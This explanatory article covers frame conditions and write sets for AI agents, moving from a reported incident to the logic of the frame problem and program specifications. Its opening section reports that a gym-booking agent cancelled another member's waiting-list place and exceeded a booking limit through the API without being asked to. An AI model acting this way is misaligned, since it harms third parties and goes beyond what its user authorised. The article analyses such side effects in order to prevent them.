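# Limiting which parts of the world an AI agent may change: frame conditions, side effects and shared state

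## What does it mean to limit what an agent may change?

A frame condition is a statement that everything outside a named set of things stays unchanged. Researchers in logic and software engineering developed such statements decades ago for robot plans and program procedures. Frame conditions have a new use now that companies sell AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to book, edit, delete and send things on a person's behalf, often in systems that other people also use. Someone who asks an agent for one change usually wants everything else left as it was, but seldom says so.

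### The gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported a small and fairly clear case involving a man it called Andrew, who had an agent that booked his gym classes. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) identifies him as Andrew Bird, a software developer. He ran the agent on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to websites, calendars and messages. Bird writes in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

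The agent first discovered that it could book classes months beyond the gym's limit. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. According to *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, The Indian Express's retelling of ABC's report, the agent later replied that it had removed the person in first place and that Bird had moved from fourth to third. It described the removal as a test of whether the booking software checks who is cancelling a reservation. The software had no such check. Bird told the agent to put the person back, but it could not, and the person would have to rejoin the list, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports. A day after ABC's report, Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, connected the incident with specification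 gaming, which means reaching an objective by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended (ASD, 2026).

Bird's request mentioned only his own position on the list, but the agent removed the person in first place. Bird could move up only if someone ahead of him left the list or fell back, so no edit confined to his own place could have helped him. According to The Indian Express, he had asked whether a move was possible, which an agent can answer without changing anything.

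The story comes from one man, Bird, who works for a company that sells AI products, and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* records considerable public doubt about it. Bird's own essay, written the week Anthropic announced its Mythos model, mentions that the bot "could" cancel other members' reservations. The claim that it did so rests on messages reported by ABC. Later in August, the security firm Aikido found some support for the story when it built an imitation gym system with the same two flaws and ran Opus 4.6 on it ten times, as TechRepublic describes. The agent booked beyond the permitted window in nine runs and cancelled another (fictitious) user's reservation in two, though nobody had told it to exploit anything. Ten runs of one OpenClaw version, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, cannot establish how often agents in general would do this, but they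 do make Bird's account believable.

### A vocabulary for changes

An agent is a language model with a goal and with tools for acting on something outside itself. A chatbot returns text, while an agent picks a step, observes what happens and picks the next, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. The program around the model, called a harness, runs this loop. *Planarian* (2026) describes the harness as sending the model its context, interpreting the output, invoking whatever tool the output names, and adding the result to the context for the next round. A tool call is a single request to other software, such as a request to cancel a particular reservation.

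A state variable is a feature of the world whose value can change over time, such as whether a given member is on a given waiting list. Logicians call it a fluent, a term also used in Toronto Metropolitan University's course slides on reasoning about actions. An effect is a change in a state variable that an action brings about. A side effect is an effect, harmful or not, that the agent was not asked to bring about. It need not be accidental. The agent moved Bird up by removing the first person, and that removal was a side effect because Bird had not asked for it.

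A precondition is what must be true before an action, and a postcondition is what must be true after it. Researchers in planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, have long described actions this way. *Contract2Tool* (2026), which studies how to learn such descriptions for agents' tools, traces the practice to STRIPS, an early planning system that describes each action by the conditions it needs and the effects it produces.

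### Enrolling Ann

For example, an agent might be asked to enrol Ann in course CS100 using a university's registration system. The course has a limit of 30 students and currently has 29 enrolment records. The system also holds a waiting list for the course, a fee balance for each student and an outbox of messages. The state variable enrolled(Ann, CS100) is "yes" if the system holds an enrolment record for Ann in that course, and "no" otherwise. A prime marks a variable's value after the agent acts.

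- Precondition: enrolled(Ann, CS100) = no, and CS100 has fewer than 30 enrolment records.
- Postcondition: enrolled′(Ann, CS100) = yes.
- Write set: W = {enrolled(Ann, CS100)}.
- Frame condition: for every state variable v that is not in W, v′ = v.

The write set contains the state variables that the agent may change on this task, and here there is only one. The frame condition means that every other student's enrolments stay the same, as do Ann's in other courses. The limit of 30, the people on the waiting list and their order, every fee balance (including Ann's) and the messages in the outbox also stay the same. The number of enrolment records rises from 29 to 30, but it doesn't need to be in the write set if the system counts the records whenever it needs the number. If the system stores the number in its own field, that field belongs in the write set too.

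The postcondition alone would not limit what else the agent changes. An agent could raise the limit to 40, delete Bob's record, clear Ann's fees and write to everybody on the waiting list, and Ann would still get her place. Some tests for agents have the same gap. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a study of agents on business software, uses checking programs that look only for the requested state. In one run, an agent was supposed to create one problem record and created two, but the run counted as a success because a matching record existed.

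*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) supplies the missing half. It presents a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of goal conditions and, separately, a set A of writes that the user has authorised, including a small allowance for bookkeeping. The scoring program goes through the trace τ, which is the record of the agent's tool calls, collects the set W(τ) of writes that succeeded, and computes

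CD(τ) = W(τ) \ A,

that is, the writes that remain after one takes away the authorised ones. The paper's name for the remainder is collateral damage. If a user wants to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and the agent cancels that meeting and then the series, the goal check passes and the series cancellation remains. The measure registers only that a write fell outside the permission, not how much harm it did.

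This measure differs from the frame condition for Ann in two ways. First, an authorised write in the benchmark specifies the tool, the operation, the record and the fields, whereas a write set only specifies variables. If enrolled(Ann, CS100) is in the write set, an agent may switch Ann's enrolment on or off, and only the postcondition rules out "off". Second, the frame condition compares only the states before and after the task, so an agent that deletes Bob's record and then restores an identical one satisfies it. A score based on the trace would count both writes. That seems better, since somebody else could have taken Bob's place before his record was restored.

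A write set permits changes but does not require them. If CS100 fills up before the agent acts, the agent should change nothing and report back. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of tool interfaces, allows for such outcomes in its model of a task. Its example is an update that should go ahead only if the record has not changed in the meantime. *Task Success Is Not Enough* similarly leaves A empty for ambiguous requests, because the agent should ask before it writes anything. If Bird's question is read literally, his agent's write set was empty too.

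Whoever sets the task has to decide which changes to permit. Many people would want Ann to get a confirmation, but the write set above doesn't include that message, so it counts as a side effect unless the person setting the task adds it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* presents its boundaries as a default that others can inspect, and doesn't claim that they are right everywhere.

A frame condition names the few things an agent may change, so it protects the fee balances and the outbox even if nobody thought of them, whereas a list of prohibitions covers only what its writer anticipated. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) asked, with some irritation, whether Bird was supposed to request a class without hacking anything or kicking anyone off a list. In TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, an editor does more or less that by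 adding a line to all his prompts against bypassing restrictions, exploiting vulnerabilities, altering another person's booking or doing anything irreversible without asking. He concedes that one sentence will not solve the wider problem.

### Predicting, requiring and enforcing

The words "nothing else changes" can express a prediction, a requirement or a restriction, and much confusion comes from taking one for another.

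Frame conditions, read as predictions, are part of the agent's model of what its calls do. An agent that reads the waiting list and then enrols Ann has to assume something about whether the list is still correct. The Toronto slides treat frame axioms, formulas that each specify that one action leaves one state variable unchanged, as necessary for any reasoning about actions; the difficulty of writing them all is the frame problem. These predictions can be false for ordinary reasons. The tool may do more than the agent expects. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Approved Actions* that a database update can be approved and succeed, yet leave behind a notification that nobody approved. An enrolment call that also put a welcome message in the outbox would be an example. The agent may also be looking at the wrong record. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) set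 up a simulated shop in which a lookup matched two customers. When the lookup returned the wrong one first, agents wrote to that customer's account. An agent could make the same mistake at a university with two students called Ann.

A limit on what an agent may change can be a requirement about the agent's conduct, such as TechRadar's extra line or a company policy. The requirement still applies if the agent breaks it. Instructions and policies are text, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) argues that text cannot make an agent comply. Training makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026, and its head of safety systems told Live Science that the model had fallen short on staying within scope and authorisation.

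A restriction is a limit that software enforces, so the agent cannot make the change whatever its instructions are. For instance, the registration system might issue the agent credentials that let it write only to Ann's CS100 record. Bird's essay mentions that the gym's software did check authorisation on some operations, which may be why his agent could remove a person but not restore one. In Aikido's imitation, only the website enforced the one-week booking limit, so an agent could bypass it by sending requests directly to the API, the interface through which programs use the system.

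Each of the three can hold while the other two fail. Suppose that the enrolment call changes only Ann's record, as the agent predicted. The agent has instructions to make no other change, but it makes a second call that clears Ann's fee balance. The prediction about the enrolment call was correct, but the agent broke the requirement, and the system had no restriction to prevent the second call.

Suppose instead that the agent, with the same unlimited credentials, enrols Ann and stops. While it works, a student, Carol, joins the waiting list through the university's website. The agent has kept the requirement, though no software would have stopped it from breaking it. Its prediction that the waiting list would stay the same is false. The frame condition for the task, read literally, is also false, because v′ = v is a claim about the whole system, whoever acts on it, while a requirement on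 conduct covers only the agent's own changes.

This time the agent has credentials only for Ann's record. Its instructions forbid even attempting other changes, but it tries to clear the fee balance and gets an error message. Carol joins the list as before. The agent broke the requirement and predicted wrongly, but the restriction held, and the agent changed nothing outside the write set.

In the gym case, nobody had stated the requirement and the software had no restriction to enforce it. The missing restriction came to light when the agent cancelled a real person's reservation. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the case was a textbook alignment failure and that the real risk was fragile infrastructure with no authorisation checks. Both can be true, because the first remark is about the agent's conduct and the second is about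 the software that should have refused the call. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told the magazine that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually refuse to do such things. If he is right, agents' conduct has improved, but any gym with the same flaw still depends on agents behaving well.

Many restrictions rest on predictions, which can be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues propose a program, the Airlock, that every tool call has to pass through. The agent must attach a proof that the call respects an agreed contract, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof checks. But the proof concerns a model of what the tools do, so if the model leaves out the welcome message, a call with a valid proof can still send it. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement also can't fix a contract that says the wrong thing. If the contract doesn't protect the course limit, the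 agent is free to raise it. Errors can also block correct actions. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a gate that blocks actions that conflict with its own record of the task, and found that this happens when the record is wrong. If such a gate counted 30 enrolment records in CS100 when there were 29, it would block Ann's enrolment.

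## Why is it hard to say that nothing else changes?

The frame condition for Ann's enrolment took one line. A program that has to prove what its actions will do needs the same information about every action it might take. An ordinary logical description of an action doesn't supply it, because it specifies what the action changes but leaves open whether anything else also changed. The frame problem is the difficulty of supplying this information without listing, for each action, everything that stays the same.

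### The missing telephone

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would choose a plan by proving that the plan reaches its goal. They tried the method on a telephone call. The plan has two steps, looking up a number and dialling it, and their premises amount to this:

- The caller has a phone book, and the other person's number is in it.
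- Anyone who looks up a listed number in a phone book they have then knows the number.
- If the other person is at home and the caller has a telephone, dialling the number puts the two in conversation.
- At the start, the other person is at home and the caller has a telephone.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, although most people would accept that the plan works. The facts about the telephone and the other person's whereabouts describe the situation before the lookup, but the caller dials afterward, and no premise establishes that those facts still hold. The telephone could vanish during the lookup without contradicting any premise. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding to the second premise that a lookup does not change where the other person is or what the caller has. They admitted that these additions were "quite ad hoc".

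Each addition is a frame axiom, and McCarthy and Hayes saw that a longer plan would need many of them. With n actions and m state variables, we might have to write m × n axioms.

McCarthy and Hayes's first remedy gave the frame problem its name. They attached a set of state variables to a "frame" and described each action by naming the variables it changes, "all others being presumed unchanged". They borrowed the idea from assignment statements in programming. The statement location(p) := y changes the location of p, and the programmer doesn't have to add that every other variable keeps its value. Because the move may fail, they replaced y with tryfor(y, x), which equals y if p reaches y and the starting point x if something blocks the way.

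Presuming that nothing else changes is a good idea, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved, because a classical proof has no step for presuming something. The later remedies differ mainly in what they use in place of that step.

### Lists of additions and deletions

The planning system STRIPS builds the presumption into the program. It stores the state of the world as a set of facts. Besides its preconditions, each action has an add list of facts that become true and a delete list of facts that stop being true. To move Ann from CS100 to another course, CS200, the add list would contain enrolled(Ann, CS200) and the delete list enrolled(Ann, CS100). The program then computes

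new state = (old state \ delete list) ∪ add list.

Bob's enrolment stays in the set because the program never touches it. Researchers call this the sleeping dog strategy. It takes very little computation, because the work depends on the length of the two lists, not on the number of other facts.

The savings depend on knowing the whole state at the start. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that STRIPS applies only where an agent can have complete information. For example, an agent that has read only the first page of a waiting list cannot assume that people missing from that page are missing from the whole list.

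Copying old facts forward can also give wrong answers. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, imagines a robot that moves next to one of two adjacent windows. If the add and delete lists mention only that window, the program keeps the old fact that the robot is not next to the other one. This is wrong if the robot stopped between the windows and is now next to both.

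### Presuming no change unless something forces it

Other researchers wanted to put the presumption inside the logic, where they could reason about it. This is hard in classical logic because it is monotonic, so adding a premise never removes a conclusion. But a presumption of no change has to be withdrawn whenever somebody thinks of a new exception. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, moving an object doesn't change its colour unless it ends up in a pot of paint.

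Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, tells how the logician Raymond Reiter proposed a way around this in 1980 by adding default rules to logic. A default rule of persistence might be that if a person was in the room before an action, and we can consistently assume that they are in the room afterwards, we conclude that they are. Suppose Alice is in the room and Bob enters from outside. Nothing conflicts with Alice's still being there, so the rule yields that she is. A matching rule for people outside does not apply to Bob, because his entering contradicts the assumption that he stayed out.

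The definition seems circular, because what one can consistently assume depends on what the rules have already produced. Reiter therefore looked for sets of conclusions that the rules reproduce when one applies them to the set. There can be several such sets, and a conclusion follows only if it belongs to all of them.

John McCarthy's own 1986 proposal was similar. He treated every change as an abnormality and accepted only histories in which the set of abnormalities could not be made smaller. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale, found a simple story for which this method fails. Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Somebody loads the gun, waits, and shoots at Fred.

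In the expected history, the gun becomes loaded and Fred dies. In a rival history, the gun becomes loaded but mysteriously unloads during the wait, so Fred survives. Each history has two changes, and neither set of changes contains the other. Minimising change therefore doesn't rule out either history, and the logic cannot prove that Fred dies.

The Yale shooting problem damaged the reputation of default rules in general, somewhat unfairly by Lifschitz's account. Hanks and McDermott had restated their story in Reiter's logic, but they used a default that minimised abnormality instead of Reiter's own rule of persistence, which nobody had yet tried on a worked example. Programmers later combined that rule with effects written as one-way rules, which blocks the odd history in which the gun unloads itself. That history depends on reasoning backwards from Fred's survival to an empty gun, and a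 rule that runs from a loaded gun and a shot to a death doesn't permit that step. By 2001 a version of Reiter's rule was used in the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed.

### Listing the causes of each change

Andrew Haas suggested in 1987 that listing causes could replace the presumption. Schubert developed the idea and named it explanation closure. For each kind of change, one lists every action that could have produced it. For example, if a robot was holding an object before an action but not after it, the action was either putting the object down or dropping it. Walking across the room is neither, so a robot that was holding the object before walking still holds it afterwards. The proof uses only classical logic and needs no axiom about what walking leaves unchanged.

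A frame axiom lets us infer that something stayed the same from the action that took place, while explanation closure lets us infer it from the absence of any action that could have changed it. The difference matters in Schubert's example, where a man walks across a room while a robot carries off a box with a ginger cat in it. A frame axiom that walking leaves colours unchanged would be false in general, because somebody might paint the cat while somebody else walks. But if only painting or dyeing can change the cat's colour, and nobody did either, we can infer that the cat is still ginger.

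Explanation closure also avoids some unwarranted conclusions. Suppose the robot drops a vase that breaks only if it is fragile, and nobody knows whether it is. Minimising change leads to the absurd conclusion that the vase didn't break and so wasn't fragile. Explanation closure doesn't imply either claim, but if the vase turns out to be broken, it does imply that the robot dropped it.

### One formula for each state variable

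*The frame problem in the situation calculus* (Reiter, 1991) combines effects and explanations in a single formula, the successor state axiom. The derivation below follows *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025), the slides of the Toronto course.

Let F be a state variable that is either true or false. F(s) means that it is true in situation s, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in s. Let γ⁺(a, s) stand for all the circumstances in which a makes F true, and γ⁻(a, s) for all those in which a makes F false. The effects are then

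γ⁺(a, s) → F(do(a, s))

γ⁻(a, s) → ¬F(do(a, s)).

These formulas leave F open when neither condition holds. Explanation closure supplies the rest, on the assumption that γ⁺ and γ⁻ cover every way in which F can change:

¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a, s)) → γ⁺(a, s)

F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a, s)) → γ⁻(a, s).

Suppose that F is true after the action. If it was false before, γ⁺ must hold, because nothing else explains the change. If it was true before, γ⁻ cannot hold, because it would have made F false. In the other direction, γ⁺ is enough to make F true. And if F was true before and γ⁻ does not hold, F is still true, since only γ⁻ could explain its becoming false. Hence

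F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)).

F is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or when it was already true and the action did not make it false. The condition for making F true (γ⁺) and the condition for making it false (γ⁻) must never hold together, or the effects would contradict each other. Because the formula covers every action a, it contains all of F's frame axioms. When neither γ⁺ nor γ⁻ holds, it reduces to F(do(a, s)) ≡ F(s), which means the action leaves F unchanged.

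Now let F be Ann's enrolment in CS100, and suppose that three tools can affect enrolments: enrol(x, c), drop(x, c), and cancel(c), which removes everybody from a course. The successor state axiom is

enrolled(Ann, CS100, do(a, s)) ≡ a = enrol(Ann, CS100) ∨ (enrolled(Ann, CS100, s) ∧ a ≠ drop(Ann, CS100) ∧ a ≠ cancel(CS100)).

If a is enrol(Ann, CS100), the first part is true and Ann has her place. The same axiom with Bob's name in place of Ann's shows what the action does to him. Enrolling Ann is not the same action as enrolling Bob, dropping Bob or cancelling the course, so the axiom reduces to enrolled(Bob, CS100, do(a, s)) ≡ enrolled(Bob, CS100, s). Bob has a place afterwards if and only if he had one before. People assume almost without noticing that these actions are different, but a logical proof needs the unique name axioms to establish it.

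Variables with more than two values work similarly. Ann's fee balance is b after an action if the action set it to b, or if it was already b and the action did not set it to another amount. Each action has a separate axiom for its preconditions. Without this axiom for enrol(Ann, CS100), the successor state axiom would imply that the action enrols Ann even when the course is full.

### Forty tools and 500 variables

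Suppose an agent has 40 tools for a system with 500 state variables, and each tool changes 3 of them. There are 40 × 500 = 20,000 pairs of a tool and a variable, and the tool changes the variable in 40 × 3 = 120 of them. The other 19,880 pairs each need a frame axiom, whereas Reiter's method needs 500 successor state axioms, one per variable.

Soutchanski counts two frame axioms for each combination of tool and variable, one for when the variable stays true and one for when it stays false, so his worst case is 2 × 40 × 500 = 40,000. He counts 540 axioms for Reiter's method, including a precondition axiom for each tool but leaving out the unique name axioms. Those axioms distinguish 780 pairs of tools, though software can do that by comparing names.

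Most of the 500 axioms are trivial, because the 120 effects can involve at most 120 variables and no tool changes the remaining 380 or more. Reiter's method is also easier to maintain. A forty-first tool with three effects would require editing three successor state axioms and adding a precondition, rather than writing 497 new frame axioms.

If somebody forgets a frame axiom, the program fails to prove something true, as happened with the telephone. If they instead forget to add a tool's effect to a successor state axiom, the program can prove that a variable stayed the same when the tool changed it.

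Even a short description can require long reasoning. Thielscher distinguishes the effort of writing down what stays the same from the effort of computing it. After a ten-step plan, a program checking whether Bob still has his place may have to apply Bob's axiom ten times. Thielscher's fluent calculus updates a description of the whole state at each step, much as STRIPS does, but it can leave part of the state unknown.

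### What the solution assumes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical frame problem is "more-or-less solved". That seems right if the problem is to state briefly what a known set of actions leaves unchanged. Reiter was more guarded, promising "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his subtitle. Soutchanski explains the "sometimes" by saying that the method, in its basic form, covers simple actions that happen one after another, have definite effects and take no time. *Explaining Explanation Closure* (Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas, 1996) likewise says the claim for explanation closure is about serial worlds with fully specified actions.

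The most demanding requirement is that every action able to change the state is known and described. This is the closed-system assumption, called "causal completeness" in Soutchanski's slides. Suppose the university runs a program each night that removes students with unpaid fees, but the axioms don't include it. An agent enrols Ann in the evening and checks the course the next morning. It knows of no action that could have removed Bob, so the axioms prove that he still has his place, even if the program has deleted his record.

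Adding the missing causes to an axiom can make it true but too weak to prove what a plan requires. Schubert's example is the money in his pocket, which he needs for a bus. An axiom that says only spending reduces the money is false if someone could steal it. Adding theft to the list of explanations would make the axiom true, but he could no longer prove that he has the fare, because nothing in his plan rules out a theft. Applied outside their small room, his robot axioms even imply that when the robot picks up a box, nothing anywhere has moved sideways in the meantime.

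Schubert thought that using probabilities was the most promising way forward. For example, people know that a penny left on the pavement is much more likely to be there the next day than a dollar bill. A place on a popular waiting list in the first week of term is presumably more like the dollar bill, because someone may soon take it.

The basic method also assumes that actions happen one at a time, each leading from one situation to the next. McCarthy and Hayes already expected that such descriptions would have to be replaced by ones that allow parallel actions. Schubert extended explanation closure to overlapping actions, but to prove that the actions succeed, he confined the man and the robot to separate corridors. Two students trying to take the last place through a registration system are not separated in this way.

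Actions with uncertain results are another difficulty. Soutchanski's example is a coin toss. For an agent, the usual case would be an enrolment request that times out, after which Ann may or may not have a place. The axiom for her enrolment cannot express this uncertainty, so the modeller has to add another variable that determines the outcome, or the agent has to look again. Indirect effects are also difficult, because the modeller must work them all out beforehand and write them in as if they were direct. Lifschitz gives this as the reason the Shuttle program used defaults instead of explanation closure.

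Researchers have extended the basic method to cover time, continuous change, overlapping actions and some indirect effects, and the encyclopedia's verdict rests partly on that work. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a deeper objection, that "most things stay the same" is true only for some choices of state variables.) The closed-system assumption is harder to remove with such extensions, because somebody has to know about the nightly program before even a better notation can describe it. On a system that many people and programs use, the accuracy of an agent's axioms depends on how completely somebody has listed everything else that writes to the system.

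### Why a good prediction does not protect Bob

Suppose the inventory is complete and every prediction is correct. This time CS100 is full, with 30 enrolment records, including Bob's, and a planning program has the goal that Ann should have a place. It cannot enrol her yet because the precondition fails. However, the axiom for Bob's enrolment lists drop(Bob, CS100) among the actions that end it. The program can therefore prove that dropping Bob leaves 29 records and that it can then enrol Ann, which gives her a place.

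The proof is sound. The presumption of no change supports the proof by guaranteeing that nothing fills the place again between the two steps. More accurate axioms would make the plan more dependable but no less likely. In the gym case, a perfect model of the booking system would have predicted that the removal moved Bird up.

Precondition axioms don't help here, because they describe which calls the software accepts. If the registration system lets any user drop any student, the correct precondition for drop(Bob, CS100) is only that Bob has a place in the course. An axiom that also required Bob's consent would describe the system falsely, and the system would still carry out the call without his consent.

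To rule the plan out, one has to change the goal. Thielscher writes Holds(f, s) when state variable f is true in situation s. The notation turns state variables into things that a formula can quantify over. With s₀ for the situation at the start, s₁ for the one at the end and W for the write set, the goal becomes

Holds(enrolled(Ann, CS100), s₁) ∧ ∀f (f ∉ W → (Holds(f, s₁) ≡ Holds(f, s₀))).

The plan that drops Bob and a plan that raises the course limit both fail this test, because neither Bob's enrolment nor the limit is in W. A program that acts only on plans it can prove to meet the whole goal would leave the course alone and report that it is full. The successor state axioms are still useful to such a program when it has a plan to check. If there are 500 true-or-false variables and one of them is in W, the program must prove that the plan leaves the other 499 unchanged.

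But W comes from the task rather than from the axioms, which list what each tool changes. W lists what the task permits the agent to change, so it is closer to the write permissions that programmers put in a procedure's specification. If the task were to withdraw Bob at his own request, the axioms would be the same, but W would contain Bob's enrolment instead of Ann's.

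## How do program specifications state what a procedure may change?

A procedure is a named piece of program that other programs call, much as an agent calls a tool. Its specification is a contract with those callers. If the precondition is true when the procedure starts, the postcondition will be true when it finishes, so programmers can use the procedure without reading its code. But callers also rely on parts of the state unrelated to the procedure, so a useful contract also has to cover what stays the same.

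### Two readings of one postcondition

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*, brought the frame problem from AI planning to such contracts. Their example is also a university, with a procedure enrolInCourse that gives a student s a place in a course c. Their version stores the head count, size(c), as a state variable of its own, so the procedure has two effects. In the notation used for Ann, the specification is roughly this:

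- Precondition: enrolled(s, c) = no, and size(c) < limit(c).
- Postcondition: enrolled′(s, c) = yes, and size′(c) = size(c) + 1.

A specification can be read loosely, to mean that the procedure has at least the stated effects, or tightly, to mean that it has those effects and no others. Most people would assume the tight reading, but the formulas, like Ann's postcondition, support only the loose one. If the program also deletes Bob's record, the course has 29 records but a head count of 30, so the system will turn away the next student even though there is a free place.

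The obvious repair is to write the missing conditions into the postcondition:

- enrolled′(t, d) = enrolled(t, d) for every student t and course d, except the pair s and c.
- size′(d) = size(d) for every course d other than c.
- limit′(d) = limit(d) for every course d.

Fee balances, waiting lists and the outbox need similar lines. Borgida and colleagues complain that such specifications become long and hard to change. If the university adds library loans to a system with 40 procedures, someone has to add a line about loans to nearly all of their specifications.

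### Declaring the write set

Specification languages let the author declare a write set, which is the set of things a procedure may change. The declaration implies the frame condition, so nobody has to write it out. The languages that Borgida and colleagues discuss differ in how finely they can specify the set.

Z, a notation based on set theory, uses the letter Δ to mark a whole group of variables as changeable and Ξ to mark it as unchanged. If enrolments, head counts and limits belong to one group, enrolInCourse needs Δ, and the specification's author must state separately that the limits stay the same.

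A specification in VDM, the Vienna Development Method, lists individual variables and marks whether the operation may write each one or only read it. COLD, a design language developed at Philips, has a similar list of what a procedure may modify. In VDM, allowing writes only to enrolled and size protects the limits and the fees. But enrolled is a single variable holding the table of all enrolments, so permission to write to it covers Bob's place as well as Ann's. The postcondition must therefore again include the line about other students.

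A Larch specification can name the particular objects a procedure may change. It can permit changes to only the student s and the course c that the caller passes in, so protecting Bob takes no extra line. This still allows more than the task requires. If the student's record also holds the fee balance, a procedure that may modify the record may also clear the fees.

### Where the declarations fail

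Suppose a procedure enrolOrWait enrols a student if the course has room and otherwise puts the student on the waiting list. Its write set has to include everything that either branch may change, namely the enrolment, the head count and the waiting list. If Ann applies for a full course, the postcondition requires only that she be on the waiting list afterwards. A program that puts her on the list and also resets the head count to 0 satisfies the postcondition and stays within the write set, which includes the head count because the other branch may change it.

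The author therefore needs a different frame condition in each branch. If the course is full, enrolments and the head count must stay the same, and if the course has room, the waiting list must stay the same. The declaration was supposed to make these lines unnecessary, and a procedure with three independent conditions can have eight such cases.

Combining procedures is worse. Suppose that Ann is in CS100 and wants to move to CS200. It would be convenient to specify the move as the effects of dropCourse(Ann, CS100) together with those of enrolInCourse(Ann, CS200). On the loose reading, this works. Ann loses one place and gains the other, and both head counts change by one. On the tight reading, dropCourse changes nothing except Ann's enrolment in CS100 and that course's head count. Hence

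enrolled′(Ann, CS200) = enrolled(Ann, CS200) = no,

while enrolInCourse requires

enrolled′(Ann, CS200) = yes.

If an author joins the two specifications into a description of one change, they contradict each other and no program can satisfy both. Calling the two procedures one after the other causes no contradiction, because each frame condition then covers only its own step.

Borgida and colleagues find the problem particularly acute in object-oriented specifications, where a specialised procedure inherits the specification of a general one and adds to it. For example, if enrolling a sponsored student must also send the sponsor a bill, this contradicts a general rule that enrolment changes nothing else. Without that rule, the two specifications can be combined, but they don't protect anything else from change.

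### Listing the procedures for each variable

The remedy is to leave the postconditions loose and to put the frame conditions somewhere else. For each state variable, the author lists the procedures that may change it. This is explanation closure, applied to procedures instead of a robot's actions:

- If enrolled(s, c) changed, the procedure was enrolInCourse(s, c) or dropCourse(s, c).
- If size(c) changed, the procedure was enrolInCourse(s, c) or dropCourse(s, c) for some student s.
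- If limit(c) changed, the procedure was setLimit(c, m) for some number m.

As in the planners' version, it follows that a call to enrolInCourse(Ann, CS100) leaves Bob's place and the course limit as they were.

The two difficult cases become manageable. An entry in a list can include a condition, so the author can write that enrolOrWait(s, c) changes size(c) only if the course has room. The specifications of dropCourse and enrolInCourse no longer contradict each other, because neither has a frame condition. The author combines their effects in a new procedure, changeCourse, and adds it to the lists for enrolments and head counts.

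The lists also help find mistakes. An author who must list everything that changes a head count may notice that the procedure for cancelling a course should reset it but doesn't. Borgida and colleagues suggest an algorithm that generates the lists from the pre- and postconditions, provided the author writes these in a restricted language.

The drawback is again the closed-system assumption, since the nightly program that removes students with unpaid fees makes the list for enrolled(s, c) false. A write set declared on enrolInCourse would still be true, because it describes only that procedure, whatever other procedures exist. But for the same reason, no one can use it to determine whether Bob still has his place the next morning. A list by variable makes this possible if the list is complete, which is plausible for a specification that one team keeps in one document but much less so for a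 system to which several departments attach their own programs.

### Separation logic

Both methods identify parts of the state by name, but in a running program two names can refer to the same thing. Programs keep much of their data in memory cells that they reach by address, and two variables may hold the same address, which programmers call aliasing. If x and y are aliases, a procedure that changes only the cell at x also changes the cell at y, so a frame condition that protects "everything but x" is no longer clear.

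Separation logic deals with this by describing memory in parts that cannot overlap. Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification*, a set of course notes, credits it to John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn, Samin Ishtiaq and Hongseok Yang, who built on early work by Rod Burstall. It extends an older notation in which {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the program C runs, Q is true afterwards. O'Connor, Linares Arévalo and Rizkallah (2026), in *Uniqueness is Separation*, give compact definitions of the new symbols, in which the store is the collection of memory cells in use:

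- emp means that the store is empty.
- x ↦ v means that the store consists of exactly one cell, at address x, and that the cell contains v.
- P ∗ R means that the store can be split into two parts with no cell in common, such that P is true of one part and R of the other.

The frame rule is an inference with one premise. From

{P} C {Q}

infer

{P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R},

provided that C does not assign to any program variable mentioned in R. A proof about a small store thus carries over to a larger one, and whatever was true of the extra part is still true of it afterwards.

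For example, suppose the cell at address a contains 1 if Ann has a place in CS100 and 0 if she doesn't. Bob's cell is at address b, and the head count is at address n. The command [a] := 1 puts 1 into the cell at address a. A program enrols Ann with two commands, [a] := 1 and then [n] := 30.

1. {a ↦ 0} [a] := 1 {a ↦ 1}, by the basic rule for writing to a cell.
2. {a ↦ 0 ∗ n ↦ 29} [a] := 1 {a ↦ 1 ∗ n ↦ 29}, by the frame rule with n ↦ 29 as R.
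3. {n ↦ 29} [n] := 30 {n ↦ 30}, by the basic rule again.
4. {a ↦ 1 ∗ n ↦ 29} [n] := 30 {a ↦ 1 ∗ n ↦ 30}, by the frame rule with a ↦ 1 as R.
5. {a ↦ 0 ∗ n ↦ 29} [a] := 1; [n] := 30 {a ↦ 1 ∗ n ↦ 30}, by running the commands of lines 2 and 4 in sequence.

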